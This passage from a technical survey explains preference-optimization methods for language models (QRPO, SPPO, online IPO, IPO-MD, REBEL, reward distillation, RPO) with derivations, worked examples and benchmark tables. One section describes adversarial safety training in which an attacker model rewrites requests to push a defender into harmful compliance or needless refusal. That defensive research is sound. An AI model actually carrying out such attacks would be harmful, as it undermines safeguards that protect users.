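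Storing μ's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position takes a lot of memory. We can instead draw one or more extra tokens from μ at each position and average over those, without continuing the text. The extra draws must be independent of the response. If a_u served as its own extra draw, the bracket would be zero, which is the same problem that groups of one have, but at the token level.

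Normalizing at each token gives a different target policy. Suppose μ chooses its first token, L or R, with equal probability. After R the reward is always 0.5, and after L the second token makes it 1 or 0 with equal probability. At β = 0.1, the tilted policy puts 98.7 percent on the response worth 1. The token-level target leaves L at 50 percent, because both first tokens have an expected reward of 0.5 if μ finishes the response. After L, it picks the better second token almost every time. Its average reward is therefore 0.75, compared with 0.993 for the tilted policy. A second round would correct this, because the policy would now nearly always follow L with the better token. Zhang shows that the two targets agree only if the sum of the token-level normalizers along a response is the same for every response.

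The token-level version also remains valid when tools return random outputs mid-response. The response-level tilted policy can then be unattainable, because it may raise the probability of tool outputs, which the model does not control. The main text of Zhang's paper contains proofs but no training runs, and it lists large-scale evaluation as a next step.

### QRPO: a reward with a known normalizer

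Matrenok and colleagues change the reward so that the normalizer has a simple formula. Z(x) depends on the responses only through the distribution of their rewards under the reference policy, so anyone who knows that distribution can calculate Z(x). Their method, QRPO (quantile reward policy optimization), replaces each reward with its quantile:

q(x,y) = probability that a response from π_ref scores no higher than y

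A response that scores as high as 90 percent of reference responses or higher has q = 0.9. If rewards vary continuously, the quantiles of reference responses are uniform on [0,1] for every prompt, whatever the original rewards looked like. The normalizer is then an easy integral:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

At β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.770 for every prompt. QRPO uses this constant in the squared loss and trains on one response at a time, which can come from any source.

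The quantiles still have to be estimated, and the experiments use 1 to 20 reference responses per prompt to do this. But the standard error of an estimated quantile is √(q(1 − q)/N), which is at most 0.16 with ten samples, and the estimate has no exponential to magnify a rare high reward.

Using the quantile q as the reward changes the tilted policy, which now depends on how the original reward ranks responses but not on the size of the gaps between them. With continuous rewards, q is also the win rate against the reference policy when the higher score always wins, so QRPO has the same target as IPO with those preferences and μ = π_ref. Matrenok and colleagues show that this target resembles best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the best, with N = 1/β + 1. At β = 0.1, the tilted policy's average quantile is 0.900, compared with 0.917 for best-of-11. Using log q as the reward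 makes the match exact, and the normalizer is then β/(β + 1), but this version did slightly worse in preliminary tests.

Training raises the probability of responses with a quantile above β log Z, which are the top 23 percent of reference responses at β = 0.1 and the top 5 percent at β = 0.01. At small β, training therefore lowers the probability of almost every response it samples, and the loss doesn't control where the freed probability goes. The best chat results still came at β = 0.0003. However, the authors saw models at small β improve quickly and then degrade sharply, and they advise against such settings for models that must handle many tasks.

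They compared QRPO with DPO, one round of REBEL, and SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference policy and corrects for length. Each method had the same budget of 225 trained models. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after its correction for answer length:

| Model and dataset | Before | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 18.1 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
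| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 18.1 | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 27.6 | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 27.2 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

QRPO was first or tied for first in all four settings, though it led SimPO by less than 3 points in each. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests passed, the Llama model's average rose from 20.9 percent to 32.7 with QRPO, 30.2 with DPO and 26.1 with REBEL. The paper also reports that QRPO and REBEL show less bias toward long answers than DPO and SimPO. The results with Llama on UltraFeedback suggest the opposite, since QRPO's win rate was 65.6 percent before the length correction, 16 points above the corrected figure, while the other three methods scored lower without the correction.

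The Magpie-Air experiments used a single reference response per prompt. The estimated quantile is 1 if the training response scores at least as high as that reference and 0 otherwise, so the model trained on binary labels rather than finely graded rewards. At β = 0.0003, the two possible target log-ratios would be about 8 and −3,300. No training run fits values like these, so the results are better evidence that QRPO's loss is a useful training signal than that its exact target is correct.

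The closed form also fails when rewards take only a few values. If answers are either correct or wrong, with success rate p, every correct answer has q = 1 and every wrong one has q = 1 − p. The reward gap between them shrinks from 1 to p, so on a prompt with p = 0.01, the tilt at β = 0.1 raises the odds of a correct answer by only 11 percent. Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate normalizer for such rewards from the estimated frequency of each value, but they leave open how noisy it would be.

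## Replacing the normalizer by a constant in self-play

QRPO makes the normalizer computable by turning rewards into quantiles. SPPO (self-play preference optimization), which Wu and colleagues introduced a year earlier, uses the policy's win rate against itself as the reward and sets V(x) to one half for every prompt in every round. Both of SPPO's choices come from treating training as a game the policy plays against a copy of itself.

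### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose people prefer response P to Q 90 percent of the time, Q to R 60 percent of the time, and R to P 70 percent of the time. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. Milder cycles, such as 60 percent for each pair, can arise even if every person has a consistent ranking, because a different majority can decide each pair.

We then need another definition of the best policy. Suppose two players each choose a policy to answer the same prompt, and each player's payoff is the probability that a judge prefers its policy's answer. The payoffs add up to one. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies such that neither player can gain by changing only its policy. This game always has an equilibrium in which both players use the same policy, and no other policy beats that one more than half the time.

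In the example, the equilibrium policy gives P, Q and R probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Each response wins half its comparisons against this mixture. IPO can rank the responses differently. Against a uniform μ, P has the highest win rate (0.567, compared with 0.533 for R and 0.4 for Q), mostly because it beats Q so often. The equilibrium gives P the least probability because an opponent can exploit P by answering R.

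If one response beats every other, the equilibrium policy always gives that response. Under Bradley–Terry, this is the response with the highest reward, however unlikely the original model was to produce it.

### SPPO's rounds

Write w_t(y) for the win rate of y against the current policy π_t, again omitting the prompt. SPPO's ideal update is

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp(w_t(y)/β) / Z_t

This is the usual tilt, with w_t as the reward and π_t as the reference policy. It is also the multiplicative-weights rule, which *RSPO* (2025) traces to Freund and Schapire (1997). At each step, a player using this rule shifts probability toward the actions that do well against the current opponent.

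Each round of SPPO has four steps:

1. Draw several responses to each prompt from π_t.
2. Have a preference model compare them, and average the results to estimate each response's win rate.
3. Train π to minimize the squared loss below.
4. Make the result the new π_t, which also makes it the new opponent.

The loss is

E_{y∼π_t}[( log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − (w_t(y) − ½)/β )²]

The exact loss has V_t = β log Z_t where this one has ½. Wu and colleagues write η for 1/β, so they replace log Z_t with η/2.

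Each response has its own target, as in DRO, but the reward changes as the policy changes. Zhang contrasts this with a program that checks answers, where the result doesn't depend on which policy produced the answer. A win rate measured two rounds ago was measured against a policy that has since been updated. Zhang therefore warns that SPPO's convergence guarantee does not automatically extend to asynchronous training on stored responses.

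### What the convergence theorem needs

Wu and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from T rounds approaches the equilibrium. They measure its distance by the duality gap, which is the best win rate any opponent can achieve against the average policy minus the average policy's own worst win rate against any opponent. The gap is zero at equilibrium and shrinks as 1/√T if β grows as √T. The theorem assumes realizability, meaning some policy in the model class fits each round's regression exactly, and it applies to the loss with the true normalizer.

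The argument is short:

1. Take the logarithm of the update and add it up over T rounds. This gives log(π_{T+1}(y)/π_1(y)) = Σ_t (w_t(y) − V_t)/β.
2. A probability can't exceed one, so the left side is at most L = log(1/π_1(y)). The average win rate of y over the rounds is therefore at most the average V_t plus βL/T.
3. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, and their average under π_t is one half. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, then gives V_t ≤ ½ + 1/(8β).

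Together, these steps show that y beats the average policy with probability at most

½ + βL/T + 1/(8β)

The best choice of β is √(T/(8L)), which gives a bound of ½ + √(L/(2T)). This bound falls slowly for language models because L is large. If the initial policy gives y a probability of e^(−100), which is ordinary for a response of a few hundred tokens, the bound reaches 0.6 only after 5,000 rounds. After three rounds it is above 4, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

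The averaging also matters. The average policy picks one of the T policies at random for each prompt and answers with it, so using it would mean keeping every round's model. Developers normally release the last one. If the equilibrium gives every response some probability, as in the example, each exact round changes the KL divergence from the equilibrium π* to the current policy by a simple amount:

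KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) − KL(π*‖π_t) = (V_t − ½)/β

The right side is never negative, so the policy never gets closer to the equilibrium by this measure. With β = 0.1 and uniform starting probabilities, the first round changes the probabilities of P, Q and R to 0.525, 0.099 and 0.376, and the divergence rises from 0.143 to 0.356. After three rounds, R has 94 percent of the probability, and the probability of Q, which beats R, starts to rise again. The policy goes round the cycle, but its average over many rounds approaches the equilibrium with a suitably large β.

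### One half in place of the normalizer

Two independent draws from the same policy are equally likely to win, so the average win rate of π_t against itself is ½. V is never below the average reward, so V_t ≥ ½, with equality only if every response π_t can produce wins half the time against π_t. Wu and colleagues justified the constant ½ by imagining random preferences, under which every win rate would be ½ and there would be nothing to learn. The constant is also exact at the equilibrium.

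In between, it is too low. In the earlier example of two equally likely responses, one of which always wins, the win rates are 3/4 and 1/4, so the normalizer is

Z = ½ · [exp(3/(4β)) + exp(1/(4β))] = exp(1/(2β)) · cosh(1/(4β))

SPPO keeps the first factor and drops the second, which is therefore the sum of the probabilities that its targets call for:

| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's probability under the exact tilt | 0.622 | 0.993 |
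| Winner's target probability with ½ | 0.642 | 6.09 |
| Sum of both target probabilities | 1.03 | 6.13 |
| Winner's probability in the least-squares fit | 0.619 | 0.962 |

The average reward under π_t is one half, so the least-squares fit is the same compromise that Xu and colleagues derived for Kimi's mean-reward shortcut, except that in SPPO the average is known in advance. The extra χ² penalty they found is negligible at β = 1 but noticeable at β = 0.1.

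By Hoeffding's bound, the error V_t − ½ is at most 1/(8β), so the constant is harmless at the large values of β that the theorem requires. Zhang describes a similar approximation in General Preference Optimization, which replaces win probabilities with scores that change sign when the two responses are swapped. A policy's average score against itself is then zero, and the practical version of the method sets the log-normalizer to zero.

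### Targets in the hundreds

In practice, SPPO runs at a very small β. The settings published with UCLA-AGI's *Llama-3-Instruct-8B-SPPO-Iter3*, the model from the third round of an SPPO run, list η = 1000, which is equivalent to β = 0.001. The *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's training library recommends the same β for reproducing the paper.

At this β, a response that wins 60 percent of the time has a target log-ratio of 100, which would multiply its probability by about 10^43. A response that always wins has a target of 500. Many responses can't increase that much, because a log-ratio can't exceed −log π_t(y). For a 400-token response with an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, the limit is 200.

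The exact multiplicative-weights step would also be drastic, since a difference of 0.01 in win rate would multiply the odds between two responses by e^10, or about 22,000. In the P, Q, R example, the first round would put nearly all the probability on P and the second would move it to R. The theorem doesn't cover this regime, since the term 1/(8β) in its bound is 125.

Actual training stops long before the targets are met. UCLA-AGI's settings show one pass over each round's data with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The optimizer, RMSProp, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so making all the targets ten times larger hardly changes the steps. As in the A*-PO experiments, the log-ratios matter little beside such large targets, so each response gets an update roughly proportional to

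(w_t(y) − ½) · ∇log π(y)

This is an ordinary policy gradient with a sensible baseline of one half. The true normalizer would be a poor baseline. In the P, Q, R example, starting from uniform probabilities with β = 0.001, the true normalizer V_t is 0.566. Using it would give R a target of −32, even though R wins more than half its comparisons, and P a target of only 1.1. With one half, the targets for P, Q and R are +67, −100 and +33, so training raises the probabilities of the two responses that win more often than they lose.

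The method improved the model over its three rounds. UCLA-AGI reports that the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 31.7 percent after the first round to 35.2 percent after the second and 38.8 percent after the third. This is evidence that the update moves in a useful direction, but it does not show that the policy approached an equilibrium or that the regression fitted the win rates.

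### Separate targets for the winner and the loser

SPPO can also train on pairs with a winner and a loser. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) derives the corresponding loss with the normalizer included. In units of reward, with ℓ for the log-ratio, it is

½ · (β · ℓ(y_w) − 1 + V)² + ½ · (β · ℓ(y_l) + V)²

With V = ½, the target for β · ℓ is +½ for the winner and −½ for the loser. As in IPO, the labels 1 and 0 can replace win rates if both responses are drawn independently from π_t.

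A loss could instead set a target of 1 for only the gap between β · ℓ(y_w) and β · ℓ(y_l). Values of +½ and −½ would meet this target, but so would −3 and −4, where both responses have become less likely. If the data covered every response, the second solution would be impossible because the policy's probabilities must sum to 1. With only two responses per prompt, the lost probability can move to text that nobody has judged. SPPO prevents this by giving each response its own target, which penalizes any fall in the winner's probability. Hugging Face summarizes the claimed benefit as reducing the problem of sparse data.

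Unlike the gap between them, the separate targets depend on the constant. A gap of 1 would also be too large, because over many independent pairs it would make the policy fit twice the difference in win rates. The correct gap is ½, which IPO uses. SPPO avoids the doubling because it fits each response separately.

The library's version of the loss, "sppo_hard", always uses labels of 1 and 0, whereas Wu and colleagues trained with win rates estimated from sampled opponents. The difference matters when developers keep only the best and worst of several samples. If the higher-scoring response always wins, the best of five has an average win rate of 5/6, so a label of 1 overstates its margin over one half by 50 percent (1/2 instead of 1/3).

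### When the preference model is too sure

Estimated win rates are only as accurate as the preference model that produces them. SPPO used PairRM, which has 0.4 billion parameters. *RSPO* warns that such a small model may be wrong about responses unlike those in its training data. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, found that PairRM also often gives a near-certain win probability to one of two responses that mean almost the same thing. SPPO then trains the policy to match a huge difference in log-ratio that is mostly noise.

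Their method shrinks the margin according to how similar the responses are:

calibrated win rate = ½ + (1 − S) · (estimated win rate − ½)

S is the cosine similarity of the two responses according to a separate embedding model, with negative values set to zero. If the estimated win rate is 0.95 and S is 0.9, the calibrated value is 0.545. At β = 0.001, the target log-ratio falls from 450 to 45.

Chen and colleagues add a second term to the loss that pushes apart the policy's internal representations of the two responses, because many targets near one half could leave the model unable to distinguish between responses.

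The paper proves that the calibrated preferences still define a constant-sum game. Swapping two responses reverses the sign of the margin and leaves S unchanged, so the two win probabilities still add up to one. A policy's average win rate against itself therefore remains one half, and SPPO's constant is still justified. The proof applies when each pair is calibrated separately. The paper's general formula instead scales a response's overall win rate by its average similarity to the other samples, which would not generally keep the mean at one half.

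The calibrated game can also have a different equilibrium. If P and R in the example had a similarity of 0.5, R's margin over P would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, and the equilibrium would change from (1/7, 2/7, 4/7) to (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). This is an improvement only if similarity is good evidence that the original margin was wrong. But two answers to a mathematics problem can differ only by a sign error that makes one of them worthless.

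With Llama-3-8B, S-SPPO reached a win rate of 47.5 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0 with length correction and 52.2 percent without it. The SPPO model from UCLA-AGI scored 38.8 and 39.9, but the two models come from different training runs, so the calibration may not account for the whole difference. Chen and colleagues also report that ordinary SPPO deteriorates as training continues. UCLA-AGI's three rounds show no such decline on AlpacaEval, and their average on six standard benchmarks rose from 69.4 to 70.3, so the instability probably depends on the training setup.

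### Reaching an equilibrium by subtraction

In self-play, as in other methods, taking the difference between two responses cancels the normalizer. Gao and colleagues extend REBEL to cyclic preferences by drawing a third response from the current policy and comparing each response in a pair with it. They then regress the difference in the pair's log-ratios on the difference between the two comparison results. This method targets the same game as SPPO without assuming the normalizer is constant, but it requires an extra response.

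Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, obtained a related result by changing only the source of IPO's data, which is ordinarily a fixed set of pairs. Online IPO draws both responses from the current policy, uses a preference model to compare them, and takes a gradient step on the same squared loss, treating the samples as fixed.

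Ordinary IPO converges to the tilted policy whose reward is the win rate against μ. When μ is the policy itself, the gradient is zero only if

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(w_π(y)/β)

where w_π(y) is the win rate of y against π. The policy is then its own best response in a game where each player also pays β times its KL divergence from π_ref, so it is the Nash equilibrium of that game. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that the expected gradient of online IPO points in the same direction as self-play, in which a policy climbs its own payoff against a frozen copy of itself.

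Unlike SPPO, online IPO never replaces π_ref with the latest policy, so the original model continues to influence the result. With a uniform reference, the example gives:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO with a uniform μ, β = 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.099 | 0.376 |
| Online IPO, β = 0.1 | 0.281 | 0.198 | 0.521 |
| Equilibrium with no penalty | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.571 |

The first row is also the policy after one exact round of SPPO. Online IPO favors R because its opponent no longer often produces Q, the response that P beats easily.

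The connection holds only for the squared loss. With only two responses, the equilibrium is a stationary point of online DPO only if people are evenly split between them. Under Bradley–Terry, online DPO instead has the tilted policy for the underlying reward as a stationary point.

The IPO-MD variant draws its responses from a mixture of the current and reference policies, proportional to π^(1−α) · π_ref^α. At α = 0 it is online IPO, and at α = 1 the opponent is always the reference policy. The mixture is the equilibrium of a game with the larger penalty β/(1 − α), so α = 0.25 raises the effective β by a third. Sampling exactly from this mixture is impractical for long responses, so the implementation mixes the two models' predictions one token at a time, which gives a somewhat different distribution.

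Calandriello and colleagues tested these methods on news summarization, using a 770-million-parameter T5 model and a 3-billion-parameter preference model, with PaLM 2 as the judge. Online IPO won 60.8 percent of comparisons with online DPO, 62.1 percent with Nash-MD-PG and 79.1 percent with ordinary reinforcement learning. It won 51.5 percent against IPO-MD, a margin within the variation between training runs. The reinforcement learning comparison is the least informative, because the researchers fixed that baseline first and then chose the other methods' settings based on how well each method performed against it.

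Nash-MD-PG is a policy-gradient method with the same equilibrium as IPO-MD at the same α and β, yet IPO-MD beat it 60.8 percent of the time. The difference therefore probably comes from how efficiently each method trains. IPO-MD may train more efficiently because it updates the probabilities of both responses in a pair, which can reduce noise, while Nash-MD-PG updates only one.

### IPO-MD in safety training

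*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov et al., 2026) applies IPO-MD to a game between two different models. An attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and a defender answers it. The defender should help with harmless requests and steer harmful ones toward safe information, while the attacker tries to make the defender do the opposite. A judge compares two answers at a time because language models compare answers more reliably than they score them individually.

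The two players' payoffs do not add up to a constant. Paulus and colleagues reward the attacker for making the defender refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones, rather than for every bad answer, because it could then win by provoking gibberish. They also keep the two models' weights separate, since a model that can write good attacks is unsafe.

One version of the training uses DPO's logistic loss, and another is derived from IPO-MD. The second has a squared loss, does not assume Bradley–Terry, and draws responses from a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, approximated by a moving average of the model's weights. The moving average was then carried over to the DPO version, where training on its slightly older samples was much more stable than training only on the latest policy's responses.

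On Qwen2.5-7B, the method made attacks less successful while preserving or improving the model's general abilities. Paulus and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on HarmBench, a standard test of resistance to harmful requests. Both versions use the same game, judge and moving average, so the overall improvement is not evidence that squared loss works better than logistic loss. IPO-MD's clearest contribution here was its sampling method, which works with either loss.

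## Reward scores, win rates and binary labels as targets

REBEL fits differences in reward, SPPO fits win rates, and IPO fits binary labels that stand in for win rates. These targets lead to different policies even with unlimited data and a network flexible enough to match any of them. In the three-response example at β = 1, responses A, B and C have probabilities (0.433, 0.096, 0.471) when the target is the reward and (0.506, 0.245, 0.249) when it is the win rate against π_ref. C is the most likely response under the first policy but only slightly more likely than B under the second.

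Most of this difference comes from scale. At β = 0.21, the win rates give (0.437, 0.094, 0.468), almost the same policy as the rewards give at β = 1. Comparing a method that fits rewards with one that fits win rates at the same β therefore makes little sense. But adjusting β can't always make the two policies match. If C's reward were 10 instead of 2, for example, C's lead over A would be nine times A's lead over B in reward, but only 2.3 times in win rate.

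With binary labels, the policy that training converges to also depends on the loss. Given enough labels for independently drawn pairs, IPO converges to the win-rate policy, while DPO converges to the reward policy if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

### How large a gap the target allows

When a policy fits win rates exactly, any two of its log-ratios differ by at most 1/β, which is why the KL penalty stays effective under IPO. Reward differences have no such limit, and their effect depends on the reward's units, because doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β.

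The limit on win rates helps when a score is badly wrong. Suppose a reward model gives C a score of 10 when the correct score is 2. Fitting the rewards at β = 1 then puts more than 99.9 percent of the probability on C. Fitting win rates calculated from the same wrong scores, at the comparable β of 0.21, puts 71 percent on C, up from 47 percent. But win rates also obscure real differences, because a response that is clearly better than nearly all others has almost the same win rate as one that is vastly better.

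IPO can exceed the limit of 1/β, because its labels match win rates only if the pairs are independent draws. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a chain of n responses in which each one beats the next. If the dataset compares only neighbors, IPO puts the log-ratios of each pair of neighbors 1/(2β) apart, so those at the ends of the chain are (n − 1)/(2β) apart. For 11 responses, that is five times the limit. If the dataset compares every pair once, the ends are (n − 1)/(nβ) apart, which is below the limit.

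With three responses, adding a label that ranks the best above the worst therefore shrinks the gap between them from 1/β to 2/(3β). Fisch and colleagues point out that this is backwards, since the extra label should increase confidence in the ranking. Reward differences avoid this because the differences between neighboring responses always add up to the difference between the best and worst.

*ξ-DPO* (2026) limits the target in another way. It starts from SimPO, which defines a response's reward as its length-corrected log-probability multiplied by β. ξ-DPO converts the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses into ratios and fits the gap between them to a fixed margin ξ. This gap lies between −1 and 1 for any β. Developers can choose ξ by looking at the gaps before training, instead of tuning a margin and β together. However, SimPO has no reference policy, so a perfect fit to ξ would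 not generally produce a tilted policy.

### Noise and bias

In the example, we can estimate A's win rate of 0.523 from a single label against one opponent drawn from π_ref. That label is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.50. Replacing it with the exact probability that A beats that opponent would reduce the standard deviation to 0.16, because about 90 percent of the label's variance comes from disagreement among raters and the rest from the choice of opponent. Averaging the probability over five opponents reduces the standard deviation to 0.07. All three estimates are right on average, so their errors cancel over enough data.

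A reward score has no sampling noise, since the reward model gives the same response the same score every time. If the model overrates B by one point, perhaps because B is long, the fitted policy at β = 1 becomes (0.372, 0.223, 0.405), which makes B more than twice as likely as it should be. Sampling more responses would not fix this, because the error is the same every time.

Win rates and labels have the same weakness when they come from a model, as SPPO's win rates do. Most of the experiments below also derive their binary labels from a reward model. Labels avoid a reward model's bias only if they come from people.

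### SPPO with two or five comparisons

Wu and colleagues tested how precise SPPO's win rates need to be. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for three rounds, sampling five responses to each prompt and keeping the two that PairRM ranked best and worst. In the standard version, K = 5, they estimated the win rate of each kept response by averaging its results against all five samples, including itself. With K = 2, they averaged only over the two kept responses. The table gives the win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with and without the correction for length:

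| Round | K = 2: corrected | K = 2: uncorrected | K = 5: corrected | K = 5: uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.85 | 23.53 | 24.79 | 23.51 |
| 2 | 26.91 | 27.24 | 26.89 | 27.62 |
| 3 | 28.26 | 28.22 | 28.53 | 31.02 |

After three rounds, the corrected win rates differ by only 0.27 points, far less than the sampling error of a test with 805 prompts. Before correction, K = 5 leads by 2.8 points, probably in part because its answers were 10 percent longer. Wu and colleagues conclude that SPPO is robust to noise in the win rates.

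The two versions differ in more than noise, though. Each average includes the response's comparison with itself, which counts as one half, so the estimate can't exceed 0.75 with K = 2 or 0.9 with K = 5. With K = 2, the winner's only other opponent is the worst of the five samples, not a random one. Both versions used all five samples to choose the pair, so the K = 2 version still benefited from the extra responses.

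The test is also easy to pass because SPPO's training stops far short of its targets, so which response has the higher target matters more than how high that target is. The ablation suggests that rough win rates are good enough for this kind of training, but it doesn't show that they would be good enough to fit the tilted policy accurately.

Wu and colleagues also trained the same model for three rounds with IPO and, separately, with DPO, selecting pairs in the same way. SPPO's corrected win rate rose to 28.5 percent, while DPO finished at 22.3 and IPO at 20.1, both lower than after their first rounds. SPPO and IPO both use squared loss, so the form of the loss doesn't explain the 8-point gap between them. SPPO uses estimated win rates and gives each response its own target, while IPO uses a fixed margin between the two responses in a pair, and we can't tell from this experiment which difference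 mattered.

The DPO baseline may also have been weak. A public model from the company Snorkel, trained from the same starting point with three rounds of DPO, scored 26.4 percent. SPPO therefore beats Snorkel's DPO model by about two points and the DPO baseline by about six.

### REBEL and DPO on the same pairs

Gao and colleagues compared reward differences with binary labels on the same training data. They sampled five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored them with the reward model ArmoRM, and paired the best with the worst. REBEL fitted the difference between the two scores, while DPO used only which response scored higher. They then ran REBEL for two more rounds with new responses. Arena-Hard, in the table below, is a set of 500 difficult user requests.

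| | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected | AlpacaEval 2.0, uncorrected | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.9 | 22.6 | 22.3 | 8.10 |
| DPO | 44.9 | 41.6 | 34.0 | 8.11 |
| REBEL, round 1 | 48.3 | 41.8 | 34.5 | 8.13 |
| REBEL, round 2 | 50.0 | 48.5 | 30.4 | 8.07 |
| REBEL, round 3 | 49.7 | 48.1 | 30.0 | 8.01 |

The fair comparison with DPO is REBEL's first round, which used the same data. REBEL led by 3.4 points on the corrected AlpacaEval score and by half a point or less on every other measure. Gao and colleagues credit the finer information in the reward differences. But as in the comparison with iterative DPO, the two methods differ in both loss and target, so we can't tell which one produced the gain.

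Reward differences should help with pairs like these. The best of five responses always beats the worst, so every pair has the same label, and collecting more such labels would not show how close the two responses were. REBEL's target is the difference between the two responses' rewards, which does not depend on how the researchers selected the pair.

The source of the responses seems to have mattered much more than the loss or the target. Gao and colleagues note that DPO gets a corrected win rate of only about 28 percent when trained on UltraFeedback's original preferences, compared with 44.9 percent when trained on the model's own responses. Further rounds of REBEL improved the AlpacaEval scores but lowered the Arena-Hard score by more than 4 points, which they suspect is due to overfitting to the training set. They leave open whether a different loss would fit rewards better than squared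 loss.

### Distilling a reward model

REBEL uses a reward model from outside the experiment. Fisch and colleagues asked whether a reward model helps even if it learns from the same labels that DPO would use. In their method, reward model distillation, developers train a reward model on the preference dataset, score the dataset's responses with it, and fit the policy to the score differences. The loss is the same as REBEL's, but the method needs no new responses during training.

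The reward model pools evidence from similar pairs, though it adds no new labels. If one rater made an odd choice, a reward model trained on thousands of other comparisons can still give that pair a sensible score. Its scores are also finite, which restores the safeguard that DPO loses by skipping the reward model.

To guard against errors in a single reward model, Fisch and colleagues extend the method to a set of plausible ones. The policy should maximize its worst-case improvement over the reference policy across the set, minus the usual KL penalty. They state that the solution is one of the reward models' tilted policies, the π with the smallest KL(π_ref‖π). This is correct if the set includes every weighted average of its members, but it can fail for a small ensemble. Suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often, and one reward model scores them 1 and 0 while the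 other scores them 0 and 1. Any move away from the reference policy lowers the expected reward under one of the models, so the best policy is the reference policy itself, which is neither model's tilted policy.

The loss they use in practice is

min_i [distillation loss for reward model i] + γ · KL(π_ref‖π)

The first term fits the policy to whichever reward model it already matches best. The second keeps the policy from giving very low probability to responses that the reference policy often produces.

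Fisch and colleagues tested the method on TL;DR summaries with deliberately skewed data. A reward model trained on human preferences served as an oracle, relabelling every pair and later scoring the results. They built training sets of 30,000 relabelled pairs in which the longer summary won between 20 and 80 percent of the time. They trained the five reward models in the ensemble on subsets with different length biases.

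When the longer summary won half the time or less, every distillation method beat both DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally did best. A single distilled reward model did best when the longer summary won more than 60 percent of the time. Adding the KL term to ordinary DPO did not match distillation, so the reward targets seem to matter.

REBEL's comparison with IPO is better evidence about the target than its comparison with DPO, because REBEL and IPO both fit log-ratio differences by squared loss, IPO to a fixed margin and REBEL to reward differences. The ensemble's success is less general, because Fisch and colleagues knew that length was the source of bias and built the ensemble around it. They saw no gain when they instead used checkpoints from a single reward model's training run.

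The benefit was also small when the data was not deliberately skewed. On Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the ensemble won 65.8 percent of comparisons with the starting model, compared with 65.6 percent for the single distilled reward model and 64.2 percent for DPO. When compared directly, the single distilled model and DPO each won 48.2 percent of the time and tied the rest.

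### Varying the target and the loss separately

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the target from the loss. Its framework, RPO, fits β times the difference in log-ratios to η times the difference in reward, where η sets the scale of the reward. Developers can choose how to measure the error. NVIDIA first used RPO to train its Nemotron-4 model.

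Regression with squared error on pairs of responses gives REBEL's loss. The other option is to convert the scaled reward difference into a soft label, σ(η · difference), and apply DPO's logistic loss to it. A small difference might give a label of 0.6 and a large one 0.99. DPO is the limiting case in which every reward difference is infinite, so every label is 1.

With reward differences as targets, both losses have the same exact solution, but they weight errors differently when the fit is imperfect. Suppose one pair of responses has a target gap of 1 and a fitted gap of −1, so the policy has them in the wrong order, and another pair has a target gap of 5 and a fitted gap of 3. Both errors are 2, so squared loss penalizes them equally. The logistic loss exceeds its minimum by 0.46 for the first pair but only 0.03 for the second.

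Sun and colleagues started from Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 reward model acted as the judge whose preferences the training should satisfy. For each of 120,000 prompts, they sampled several responses and paired the one the judge scored highest with a random other one. The same judge then compared the trained models with the starting model on 1,024 new prompts. These are the percentages of wins with two stored responses per prompt:

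| Target | Loss | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary label | Logistic (DPO) | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| Reward difference | Logistic | 69.1 | 78.7 |
| Reward difference | Squared | 63.3 | 72.1 |

Switching from squared loss to logistic loss while keeping the same target raised the win rate by about 6 points at both 8B and 70B. Under logistic loss, replacing binary labels with reward differences lowered the win rate by 1.4 points at 8B, which is within the margin of error, and by 3 points at 70B, where each result comes from one run. Using four responses per prompt instead of two made no consistent difference. These results count against the view that REBEL beat DPO because REBEL's target contained more information.

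Sun and colleagues show that IPO fits their framework but did not train a model with it, so the experiment has no result for squared loss with binary labels. The setup also favors binary labels because the same judge supplied the labels and evaluated the models, so no label was wrong and no two labels conflicted. Labels from people would be much noisier, and a finer target might then help more.

Tuning may also explain some of the difference between the losses. With squared loss, changing η has the same effect as changing β, so Sun and colleagues fixed η at 1 and tuned only β, between 0.003 and 0.1. With logistic loss, η also determines how close the soft labels are to 1, so they tuned both. The judge's scores cover a narrow range, and even the best 8B model raised the average only from 5.28 to 5.66. At β = 0.003, a score difference of 0.2 corresponds to a log-ratio gap of 67, so a policy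 trained with squared loss could be very far from its targets.

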